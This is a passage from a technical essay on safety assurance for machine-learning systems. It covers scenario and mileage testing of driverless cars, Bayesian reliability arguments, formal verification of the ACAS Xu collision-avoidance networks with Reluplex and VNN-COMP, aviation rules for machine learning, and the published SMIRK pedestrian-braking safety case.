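Pairwise testing reduces this number by requiring only that every combination of two factors' values appear in at least one scene. The ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 combinations such as "fog and cyclist" or "night and wet road". Each test scene contains 45 of them, so testers need at least 16 scenes to cover all 720. In practice they need a few dozen, because some combinations repeat across scenes. They could run 30 scenes in five hours.

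If the car always fails when it meets a cyclist in fog, one of these scenes will reveal the failure. This is useful, particularly for ordinary software, where a programmer may have overlooked how two settings interact. But the car may fail only when fog, a cyclist and darkness coincide. There are 7,680 such combinations of three values, and 30 scenes can contain at most 3,600 of them, less than half. The car may also fail in only one out of ten encounters with a cyclist in fog, in which case it would probably pass a single test. The scenes also can't cover a factor that nobody listed, such as a low sun reflected from a wet road.

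Pairwise coverage also gives no failure rate. The 30 scenes give a snowstorm the same weight as a clear sky, although most customers drive in snow far less often. To turn the results into deaths per mile, an analyst would need to know how common each scene is on the road and how the car behaves in all the untested scenes. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that this kind of testing needs a statistical basis.

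### Why machine learning defeats interpolation

Engineers normally fill the gaps between tests by interpolation. If a car stops in 14 metres from 30 miles per hour and in 38 metres from 50, its stopping distance from 40 will be somewhere between the two, because the same physics applies to the tyres and brakes at each speed. The two tests therefore support a claim about every speed in between.

This reasoning is unreliable for a neural network that looks for pedestrians in camera images, because no law of physics connects its results at different distances. The network may find a pedestrian at 30 metres and at 50 metres but miss the same person at 40, where the pattern of a coat merges with a fence. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for government test teams, lists sensitivity to small changes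 in the input, which engineers call brittleness, among the reasons why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. The guidebook warns that such factors make it harder to generalise from particular tests, as interpolation does. It does not raise these concerns about AI that follows rules written by people, which it treats as "just software".

The guidebook also mentions the number of dimensions in the network's input. Ten factors with four values each describe about a million scenes, but the network receives pixels. A black-and-white image of only 100 by 100 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Each scene therefore corresponds to an immense number of images, and a successful test uses only a few of them. Engineers cannot inspect the network's inner workings to find out whether it would handle the others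 the same way. Computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, the numbers set during training, and these generally have no straightforward meaning in terms of the task.

A neural network's failures can be scattered across the range of driving conditions rather than concentrated at the extremes. With brakes, testers know that the worst case is likely to be at high speed, with a full load, on a wet road. If the car passes there, it will probably pass under easier conditions too. A neural network may fail in an easy daylight scene, and testing the scenes that people find difficult may miss that failure.

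An average score does not reveal the worst case. Suppose two networks each find pedestrians in 99.9% of test images, and the camera takes ten images per second. The first network misses pedestrians in single images at random, so a car at 25 miles per hour travels only about a metre before the network can correct the error in the next image. The second finds almost everyone but misses people in wheelchairs in every image, so it will not detect a wheelchair user in the car's path before the car hits them.

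The mileage formula works for any system, however brittle, as long as the test miles are a fair sample of later use. But brittleness weakens the shortcuts that engineers would like to use instead of driving 275 million miles. For some small networks, a mathematical proof over all inputs can replace interpolation, and the guidebook recommends such formal methods as a supplement to physical tests.

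### Software updates

A driverless car's software rarely stays the same for 12.5 years. Developers improve it whenever testing reveals a weakness, and Kalra and Paddock point out that this may require still more miles because the car has changed since the test began. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that tests support a reliability claim only for the software version tested.

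If test miles count only for the software version being tested, the developer has to start counting again after every update. The fleet of 100 cars drives about 22 million miles a year, so with monthly updates each version covers about 1.8 million. Even with no deaths, the developer could use the formula to claim only that the current version causes fewer than 164 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit 150 times the human rate.

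Correcting a street name on the map would not justify discarding all earlier evidence. In conventional software, engineers can often show that a change affects only one function and repeat only the tests for that function. This is much harder with a neural network, because retraining can alter all its parameters at once. The new version may recognise more cyclists but fewer motorcyclists, even if its average score on a fixed set of test images is higher.

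Zhao and colleagues suggest a way to keep some of the evidence when the software changes. If a simple safety mechanism without machine learning, such as one that stops the car, prevents most accidents, the overall accident rate may stay roughly constant while the rest of the software changes. They call this only a first approximation, since the new software may make different mistakes, which the mechanism may not catch as well. For major changes, such as a thoroughly retrained network or a move to another country, they use separate failure rates for before and after the change. The miles driven before the change then count as evidence only as far as the assessor can justify a connection between the two rates.

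Developers also publish how often human drivers had to take over from the software. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of such data from Waymo, during which the software was updated many times. In the 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues recommend using forecasts from these models to plan a test programme but not to support claims about safety. Most takeovers would not have ended in a death, and a developer can make takeovers much rarer by removing common faults while rare, fatal ones remain.

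### Conservative Bayesian inference

The figure of 275 million miles is based on the assumption that the assessor knows nothing about the car before the test. That is too pessimistic if engineers have verified the emergency braking, run simulations and studied similar vehicles. The assessor can include this knowledge by using Bayesian statistics. Before the test, the assessor states how probable each failure rate is (the "prior" distribution), and then updates these probabilities with the test results. In this approach, 95% confidence does mean a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the limit.

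Nobody can justify a specific probability for every possible failure rate, so analysts often choose a mathematically convenient curve to represent these probabilities. The curve contains assumptions that they never meant to make. These hardly matter when there is plenty of data, but the result depends heavily on them when there have been no deaths at all.

Conservative Bayesian inference, the method of Zhao and colleagues, requires much less. The assessor makes one statement, for example "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times as safe as the average driver", and adds a lower limit that no car can beat, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. Infinitely many curves fit these statements, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

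If there are no deaths during the test, this worst curve has a simple form. It puts the whole 90% on a car that only just achieves the goal of being 100 times as safe. It puts the other 10% on a car that is very slightly more dangerous than the limit, because such a car is unsafe but the hardest to expose by testing. Let θ be the prior confidence, ε the goal, p the limit and c the confidence required after the test. Solving their equation for the distance gives:

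```
n = ln[ c(1 - θ) / (θ(1 - c)) ] / (p - ε)

With θ = 0.9, c = 0.95, p = 1.09 and ε = 0.0109 deaths
per 100 million miles:
n = ln(2.11) / 0.0000000108 = about 69 million miles
```

This is a quarter of 275 million miles, and the fleet of 100 cars could drive it in a little over three years. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* likewise concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing to a feasible amount.

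The drawback is that the conclusion depends strongly on the starting value of 90%. The table applies the same formula to other starting values. Its last column gives the confidence that 69 million miles without a death would justify if the value on the left were the right one to start from.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times as safe | Miles without a death needed for 95% | Confidence justified after 69 million miles |
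|---|---|---|
| 50% | 273 million | 68% |
| 80% | 144 million | 89% |
| 90% | 69 million | 95% |
| 95% | 0 | 98% |

An assessor who is already 95% confident needs no road test. One who claims 90% confidence when the engineering justified only 50% will report 95% after the test, when the correct figure is 68%. The test is also unlikely to expose the mistake, because a car exactly as dangerous as the average driver has a 47% chance of completing 69 million miles without a death. The method is conservative only in how it chooses among the curves that fit the assessor's statement, so it doesn't protect against an error in the statement itself.

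A death during the test greatly increases the driving required. If the lower limit is one death in a million billion miles, a value that Zhao and colleagues use as an illustration, their theorem requires about 1.6 billion miles to reach 95% after one death, whereas the classical calculation requires 435 million. The worst curve now puts the 90% on an almost perfect car, for which a death would be nearly impossible, so the death is strong evidence against the favourable belief. The method therefore saves a great deal of driving if the car is as good as its makers believe, but requires much more than the classical approach if somebody dies.

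The dispute is then about how an assessor can justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues would begin by asking how many of the systems that engineers verified in a similar way later proved free of dangerous faults. They also suggest basing the confidence on the simple safety mechanism, because engineers can check it by conventional methods. This is plausible for nuclear protection systems, where earlier versions of the method originated. A car's safety mechanism has a harder task because it must recognise when to stop. If it relies on the same neural network as the rest of the car to notice a pedestrian, verifying the brakes by conventional methods gives little evidence about whether the car will apply them in time.

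## A collision-avoidance network that can be checked by proof

The brittleness of a neural network matters less if engineers can prove that it behaves as required for every input in a region. Such proofs are feasible for small networks, and researchers have attempted them most often on ACAS Xu, a system that advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family, which was designed to replace the collision-avoidance equipment now mandatory on large commercial aircraft.

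### From a lookup table to 45 small networks

Once a second, ACAS Xu chooses one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means that no turn is necessary. The other four are weak turns to the left or right, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong turns, at 3 degrees per second. The choice depends on seven quantities:

- the distance to the other aircraft, the "intruder" (ρ)
- the direction in which the intruder lies (θ) and the direction in which it is flying (ψ), both relative to the aircraft's own heading
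- the speeds of the two aircraft (v_own and v_int)
- the time until they are no longer safely separated in height (τ)
- the previous advisory

The original design is a table of precomputed scores for each advisory in 120 million situations. In flight, the system looks up the nearest situation and selects the advisory with the best score. The table holds 600 million numbers and needs more than 2 gigabytes, even after its developers reduced it by a factor of 180. Older aircraft computers have room for roughly 120 megabytes, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive.

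Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. It needed 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the table's size, and its advisory differed from the table's in 2% of the situations. But it took 50 times as long to compute an answer, so they trained 45 small networks instead, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each takes the remaining five quantities as inputs, outputs five scores and has about 11,000 parameters. Only one runs at a time, which makes the system slightly faster than the table.

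In simulation, the final version of the 45 networks had 1,451 near-collisions per 10 million encounters, compared with 1,472 for the table. It reversed the direction of its advice slightly more often than the table did. The first version had 1,846, and the improvement came entirely from changes to the training.

An engineer can check the whole table by going through its entries, since the system uses nothing else. The network also computes answers for the points between entries, so even if it matched the table at all 120 million points, infinitely many inputs would remain unchecked. Julian and colleagues acknowledge that simulating millions of encounters would still leave inputs unchecked, and they suggest formal proof.

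### How Reluplex searches for a counterexample

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented a program that can produce such proofs. They applied it to a version of the 45 networks in which each network has 300 hidden units in six layers.

Every hidden unit is a "rectified linear unit", or ReLU, which computes a weighted sum x of the values from the layer before and outputs max(0, x). The unit is "active" and outputs x when x is positive, and is otherwise "inactive" and outputs 0. Its output follows a linear equation in each case, so if the case of every unit is known, the whole network is a set of linear equations. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, can then determine whether these equations have a solution within given limits.

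To prove a property, the solver looks for an input that violates it. Katz and colleagues illustrate their method with a tiny network that has one input x, two ReLUs and the output y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1 as long as x lies between −1 and 1. The search for a counterexample then looks like this:

```
Find x and y with  -1 ≤ x ≤ 1  and  y > 1

first unit active, second inactive:   y = x,   so x > 1    impossible
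first unit inactive, second active:   y = -x,  so x < -1   impossible
both active or both inactive:         x = 0,   so y = 0    impossible
```

Every case ends in a contradiction, so the property holds for all the infinitely many values of x in the range. If a case had a solution, it would be an input that violates the property, and engineers could run it through the network to see the fault.

With 300 units there are 2^300 combinations of cases, too many for any computer to check one by one. Reluplex therefore delays splitting units into their two cases. It extends the simplex method, which starts with values that break some of the constraints and repairs them in turn. Reluplex treats ReLUs the same way, letting their inputs and outputs disagree temporarily, and splits a unit only after five failed repairs. Each split also narrows the possible values of other units, and a unit whose input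 can no longer be negative must be active. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units often determined the cases of all the others. They also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids extremely long run times in the worst case.

### Ten properties and their results

The third of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tested concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. In words, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

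```
For every input with
    1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800          close
    -0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06         almost straight ahead
    ψ ≥ 3.10                 flying in almost the opposite direction
    v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960
"clear of conflict" does not have the lowest (best) score.
```

A counterexample is an input in this region with
    score(clear) ≤ score(a)  for each of the four turns a
```

All these conditions are linear, so the solver can add them directly to the network's equations. The table gives the results for all ten properties, with the total time for all the networks tested.

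| Property | Networks tested | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
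| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away, another network: "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

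The times add up to about ten days of computing. The violation of property 8 was a real fault, because the network's output contradicted the table for at least one input. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

The 35 violations of property 2 were judged acceptable. The networks tend strongly to repeat the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear" last even if the intruder is far away. That judgement may well be right, but it means that the property was wrong, and the error was discovered only when the proof failed. In an assurance case, such a violation is a defeater, and the developer would have to explain why the behaviour is harmless rather than just delete the property.

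### What verifiers can handle now

Since 2020, developers of verification programs have compared them in an annual competition. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the following year's results for 13 programs.

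The ACAS Xu networks are now easy to check. The competition includes all ten properties, the first four on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 tasks with a time limit of 116 seconds each. Three programs solved every task, including those on which Reluplex had timed out, and found that the property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main part of the competition, or 94%. This figure makes the tool look better than it is, because participants propose many of the tasks and vote on which to include. It solved 80% of a set of tasks on image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Its own developers had proposed this set and filtered out the easiest tasks. It solved 38 of the 60 tasks in another set designed to be difficult.

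The properties for image networks are also much weaker. Most require that the network's answer for a single picture stay the same if every pixel changes very slightly. One set of tasks allows the camera to move by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Engineers would prefer to prove that a car's network finds every pedestrian, but nobody can describe "a pedestrian" by linear limits on pixel values. ACAS Xu suits the method because its inputs are physical quantities, so a region such as "straight ahead and less than 1,800 feet away" is easy to write down.

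The verifiers can make mistakes. In 2026, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One newcomer made 955 such errors, partly because of a late bug, and the winner made one. The second-placed program, Vibecheck, made none, although its developers had a language model write the code over two months. A developer who uses a proof as evidence therefore also needs evidence about the program that produced it. Agreement between two verifiers helps, but many of them use the same techniques and could share an error. Ladner and colleagues hope that verifiers will eventually have to output each proof in full, so that a separate program can check it.

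### From the network's scores to a safe flight

A correct proof can still have little bearing on safety. In property 3, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and are at most 1,800 feet apart, so they would collide in less than a second. An aircraft that started a strong turn immediately would move only about 22 feet sideways in that time. A "clear of conflict" advisory here would be alarming, but proving that the network doesn't give one doesn't show whether it warns in time. To cover a warning 20 seconds ahead at this speed, the property would have to include distances of almost 39,000 feet.

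Sensor error creates a less obvious problem. The network receives measurements, which may be wrong, so a proof about intruders at 1,800 feet does not apply if the sensor reports 2,500. ACAS Xu partly allows for this by computing the scores for several possible positions of the intruder and averaging them, with more weight on the likelier positions. But property 3 can hold for every one of these positions and still fail for the average. Suppose, with invented figures, that the network gives these scores, where the lowest is best:

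| | Strong left | Clear | Strong right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible position 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Possible position 2 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 5.5 | 2 | 5.5 |

"Clear" is not the best advisory for either position, but it has the best average, so the aircraft would fly straight on. Property 5 does not have this weakness, because an advisory that is best for every position is also best on average. In the version that Julian and colleagues describe, a proof about the network alone also does not cover the code that adjusts the scores before the system chooses an advisory and combines them if there are several intruders.

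Rounding is another source of doubt, because the proofs treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round their results. Reluplex uses rounded numbers because exact ones would make it far too slow. It measures the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and corrects it if necessary, but Katz and colleagues say this does not guarantee a correct result. In earlier years, the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the specified limits by a small margin, so two programs could give opposite answers and both be right. The 2026 rules removed this tolerance for the inputs, but an input very close to the boundary may still pass or fail depending on which software runs the network. The computer on the aircraft may round differently again. Developers can reduce this problem by proving a slightly stricter property than they need.

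Finally, each property concerns a single moment, whereas an encounter involves a series of advisories and an intruder that may also turn. The aircraft could still collide even if every advisory satisfied its property, for example if the system alternated between left and right. Katz and colleagues propose combining their method with earlier work that identified regions in which the table version of ACAS X cannot lead to a collision. Some programs in the 2026 competition can also analyse a network together with the motion of the vehicle it controls. Until such a proof covers the full range of encounters, evidence about whole flights has to come from simulation and flight tests.

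### Falling back on the table

A hybrid design keeps part of the table so that engineers do not have to prove everything about the network. Before the system goes into service, they divide the possible inputs into small boxes. For each box, a verifier tries to prove that the network always gives an advisory that the table also gives somewhere in that box. The engineers delete that part of the table if the proof succeeds and keep it if the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time. In flight, a short program finds the box containing the current input and uses the network or the table accordingly.

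The available memory limits how often the proof may fail. At four bytes per number, the full table takes up 2.4 gigabytes. Only 120 megabytes are available, and the networks need 2.4 megabytes of that, which leaves room for about 5% of the table. The proofs would have to cover the other 95%. The first large network disagreed with the table in 2% of situations, and a single disagreement can force the engineers to keep the table's entries for a whole box.

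This is an example of runtime assurance. A capable component that nobody can fully verify operates most of the time, and a runtime monitor determines when to switch to a simpler, trusted fallback. The assurance case then depends mainly on the monitor and the fallback, which engineers can often check by conventional methods. They need to show that the monitor reacts in time, that the fallback can handle the situations in which it takes over, and that switching doesn't create a new hazard. For example, when an intruder crosses from one box into the next, the network might advise a left turn and the table a right turn a second later.

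Monitoring is unusually easy in the hybrid ACAS Xu because the monitor only compares a few numbers with stored limits. A monitor for a camera network has to detect from the image that something is wrong, and its developers can only measure how often it succeeds. The fallback does not help against a faulty sensor, since the table would receive the same wrong distance as the network. The proofs show only that the network agrees with the table, so any mistakes in the table remain.

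The developer may not need the network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes storing the table as a diagram of yes-or-no questions that keeps only one copy of identical branches, and compares this with the networks on small onboard computers. If the diagram reproduces every entry and fits into memory, the developer doesn't have to prove anything about the points between the entries. A neural network is much easier to justify for tasks such as recognising objects, for which nobody has a table.

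### Aviation rules for machine learning

Existing aviation standards expect developers to trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, which is impossible for a trained network. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) examined this problem and outlined what a new standard would need. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have had a joint standards committee on the subject since 2019. Its main project is a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and assuring aeronautical systems that contain machine learning. In August 2025, the two organizations planned to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but the committee's page at EUROCAE lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

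The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper with guidance that manufacturers can use before binding rules exist. In it, EASA asks for "learning assurance", meaning evidence about the data, the training and the finished model. Formal proof can contribute to the evidence about the finished model. EASA examined this use of proof in a 2023 joint report with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, which Ladner and colleagues cite. Collins also supplied the competition with networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last, and in 2026 seven programs solved all 62 tasks involving these networks.

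EASA published its first proposal for formal rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA based the proposal's detailed specifications for trustworthy AI on the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. The specifications are general and do not yet apply to particular kinds of aircraft or equipment. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add them to the regulations for each field of aviation. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still listed the third issue of the concept paper as "proposed". A manufacturer that wants to certify a network like those for ACAS Xu therefore still has to agree with the regulator, case by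 case, on which properties to prove and how much the proofs will count toward certification.

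## A pedestrian-braking system with a complete published safety case

Nobody can yet prove that a network finds every pedestrian in camera images, so its safety case has to combine several kinds of weaker evidence. Complete public examples are rare. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) provides one for the emergency-braking system SMIRK, along with the system's source code, data and test results.

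SMIRK is software that brakes a simulated car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. The car (an Audi A4), the road and the pedestrians are all part of Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator, and the developers warn against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

Its operational design domain is a single-lane asphalt road through open green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. The car drives at up to 70 km/h and there is no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. Borg and his co-authors chose these ideal conditions so that they could complete the case.

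### How SMIRK decides to brake

A radar tracks objects ahead of the car. If the car would reach an object in less than four seconds at its present speed and direction, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a neural network, which draws a box around anything it classifies as a pedestrian. The network is YOLOv5s, a freely available object detector. It has about 7.5 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 in each of the ACAS Xu networks that Reluplex checked.

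Before the car brakes, a runtime monitor that the developers call a "safety cage" checks the detection. Its main part is an autoencoder, a second network that compresses the contents of the box into 1,024 numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. It learned to do this on the training images, so it reconstructs similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the reconstruction error is above a threshold, the monitor rejects the object and SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver. A rejected object stays rejected for the rest of the encounter.

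The monitor measures how closely an object resembles the training data. Something can belong to the operational design domain and still look unfamiliar.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The structure of the case comes from AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method developed at the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work on a machine-learning component into six stages. Each stage has an argument template in Goal Structuring Notation, which developers fill in with their own evidence. The method requires 34 items to be produced or supplied, including data sets, logs and test results. Borg and colleagues believe theirs was the first complete application of AMLAS by people who had not developed it.

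| Stage | Claim about SMIRK | Main evidence | Passed to later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The recognition component meets the safety requirements assigned to it | Hazard analysis, descriptions of the system and its domain | Requirements for the component |
| 2. Safety requirements | The numerical targets express what the vehicle needs | Formal inspection of the specification | Targets for the network |
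| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Inspection of the data specification, automatic checks | Separate data for development, internal tests and verification |
| 4. Model learning | The developers chose and trained a suitable network | Development log, internal test results | The trained network |
| 5. Verification | The network meets its targets on data its developers did not use | Tests by independent engineers | Test results and known weaknesses |
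| 6. Deployment | The requirements still hold when the network runs in the car | Simulated drives, error log, design of the monitor | Support for the vehicle's safety case |

If the network fails in the fifth stage, the developers may have to collect more data, train it again or reconsider the requirements.

In the second stage, engineers from the participating organisations inspected the specification individually and then met to compare their findings. The inspection led to two new requirements, that SMIRK recognise pedestrians of any size and of any appearance.

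For the third stage, the developers wrote scripts that sent eight human figures through 616 scenarios each, varying their speed, direction and distance. The camera recorded ten images per second from a stationary car, and the simulator labelled the pedestrian's position automatically. The developers used three figures for training, two for internal tests and three for verification, so verification tested the finished network on figures that were not in its training data.

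The verification is more convincing because of this separation and because it was done by engineers from a company that had not developed the network. But the new pedestrian figures walked through the same 616 scenarios as the old ones. Hawkins and colleagues want verifiers to collect data that tests the network "to breaking point", such as unusual combinations of difficult conditions, and SMIRK's ideal domain contains few of these.

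### One requirement from the hazard to the test result

The hazard analysis found two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It could also brake for something that is not a pedestrian. The developers call this "ghost braking" and consider it slightly less severe, but the driver has no chance to counteract it. The first hazard leads to a test result in these steps:

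```
Hazard       SMIRK misses a pedestrian and does not brake
Vehicle      Brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent
Component    Identify the pedestrian when the radar predicts a collision
             in less than 4 seconds
Target       Miss the pedestrian in at most 7% of images within 50 metres
Data         Include every type of pedestrian found in the domain
Result       Pedestrian missed in 3.2% of images within 50 metres: target met
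```

The step from the component to the target is the weakest, because nobody derived the 7% limit from an acceptable number of accidents. An earlier paper by Henriksson inspired the limit. A related target, 93% accuracy within 80 metres, comes from an illustrative example in the York guidance. Borg and colleagues then checked that SMIRK could achieve this target, which shows that it is feasible, but it may still be too low.

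The data requirement covers boys, male road workers, and men and women in three styles of clothing. The three training figures were a casually dressed man, a businessman and a woman in business-casual clothes. The verification figures were a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker.

The verification data contain 92,592 images within 50 metres. The network alone missed the pedestrian in 165 of them. With the monitor switched on, the number rose to 2,927, because the monitor rejected pedestrians whom the network had found. This is still only 3.2%, but the published results for each figure show that the additional misses were very unevenly distributed:

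| Verification figure | Images missed by the network alone | Images missed with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

The child's high numbers come almost entirely from distances beyond 80 metres, where SMIRK is not required to work. The monitor's additional misses all occurred within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involved the construction worker. Since all three figures walked through the same scenarios, about a third of the images within 50 metres, or roughly 30,900, should show him. SMIRK therefore missed him in more than 8% of these images, which is above the 7% limit.

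The construction worker belongs to the domain, but his work clothes probably looked unlike anything the autoencoder had learned to reconstruct. Borg and colleagues analyse the child's results in detail, calling them "the most troublesome slice of data", but do not mention the construction worker. They conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, which is true of its average results. The construction worker's results are a defeater for the claim that SMIRK recognises pedestrians whatever their appearance. The developers could train the autoencoder on more kinds of clothing, but would then need new figures to test it.

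### The other targets

The verification results for the four main numerical targets were:

| Target | Network alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| At least 93% accuracy within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrian missed in at most 7% of images within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

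The first row understates SMIRK's performance because the calculation divides by all images, including those without a pedestrian. SMIRK with its monitor found the pedestrian in about 98% of the images that contain one.

The network alone failed the third target because it classified pyramids as pedestrians. The monitor rejected every pyramid and cube. The 23 remaining false detections were real pedestrians, for whom braking would be correct. They counted as false because the predicted and true boxes shared less than half of their combined area.

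Within 80 metres, the monitor removed 307 false detections and added 2,762 misses. It had few opportunities to remove false detections because 97% of the verification images show a pedestrian. On a real road, most objects that a radar reports are something else, so the monitor would have many more opportunities to prevent ghost braking.

With the monitor, SMIRK also fails the fourth target as the specification states it. The specification allows at most 1% of five-image sequences to contain more than one miss, and the result is 2.3%. The results table instead applies a limit of 3%, which SMIRK meets, but Borg and colleagues do not explain the change. This target is important because isolated misses cannot violate it. SMIRK must have missed the same person in several images close together, which is more dangerous than the same number of scattered misses.

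SMIRK with its monitor also missed 226 of 1,031 people who were partly outside the image. That is 22%, three times the limit set for the average miss rate. The developers had expected this and recorded it in their log of erroneous behaviour, so that engineers working on other parts of a car could allow for it.

The monitor has two further limitations. The developers switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away because it works so badly at that range. The published tests also do not show whether it would detect that the car had left its domain after sunset. The developers originally gave the autoencoder the whole image, which showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog but barely distinguished pedestrians from simple shapes. The final version uses only the area inside the box and handles the shapes better.

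### Tests of the whole system

In the sixth stage, the developers tested SMIRK in a moving car. Combining six factors, such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's direction, gave 2,430 scenarios. The developers used pairwise testing to reduce these to 25 and to choose 13 of 324 scenarios with simple shapes. They then repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical values.

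SMIRK started braking as soon as the radar predicted a collision in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, and never braked for a shape. The car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one, the pedestrian started only 15 metres ahead, and SMIRK reduced the car's speed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car's speed fell only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second.

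Both tests count as passed because the requirement is to start braking. The short distance alone does not easily explain the second result. The car would have reached the pedestrian in about a second, and full braking on dry asphalt would normally cut its speed by at least a third in that time. Either the brakes acted late or something was wrong with the simulation. The developers would have had to find out which if the safety case had included a claim about impact speed.

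### Evidence from a single simulator

"Safe" in the paper's title means that SMIRK meets its requirements inside the Pro-SiVIC simulator. The AMLAS template includes a claim that the test platform represents the platform on which the system will operate. This is true almost by definition for SMIRK, which will only ever operate in Pro-SiVIC, but it would be one of the hardest claims to support for a real car. Hawkins and colleagues require evidence that a simulator represents the real environment, and they recommend testing the actual vehicle wherever possible, partly because simulators often model sensor noise badly.

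The evidence about ghost braking would transfer least well. Almost nothing in the simulation varies except the pedestrian, the test shapes and the clouds. The network learned what a pedestrian does not look like from empty countryside and a few images of a cylinder. Rejecting cubes and pyramids does not show that it would reject a deer, a road sign or a shadow. The radar data are similarly artificial, since the developers gave all pedestrians one radar signature and all shapes another. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the system tests.

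SMIRK's developers also report from earlier work that very similar scenarios can produce considerably different results in different simulators. Moving SMIRK to a second simulator, as they recommend, would be a comparatively cheap way to find out which results depend on Pro-SiVIC, though it would not replace tests with real cameras. They expect most of the requirements to carry over to a real car, and the data and deployment stages to change most.

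### Missing hazards and the cost of the case

Two hazards may seem too few, but the narrow domain excludes many others. Ghost braking cannot cause a rear-end collision, for example, if there is no other traffic. Some omissions are harder to justify:

- The requirements cover only upright pedestrians, so SMIRK need not recognise someone who has fallen on the road. The warehouse robot's case had the same gap with kneeling workers.
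- SMIRK looks for a pedestrian only after the radar has predicted a collision. A person whom the radar misses is outside the component's safety case.
- The radar software assumes that a pedestrian will keep walking. If the pedestrian stops at the edge of the road instead, the car may brake unnecessarily even though the network has made no mistake. The requirement against ghost braking deals only with unfamiliar objects.
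- The developers rate a missed pedestrian as easily controllable because the driver can brake. SMIRK has no display to tell the driver that it has rejected an object, and nobody studied whether drivers who are used to automatic braking would react in time.

The system only brakes for one person on an empty road, but its safety case came from a two-year project involving six organisations, some of which had worked together since 2016. Much of the case is reusable, including the scripts and argument templates. But allowing the car to drive at night, for example, would require new data, training and tests, and a review of every claim that depends on daylight.

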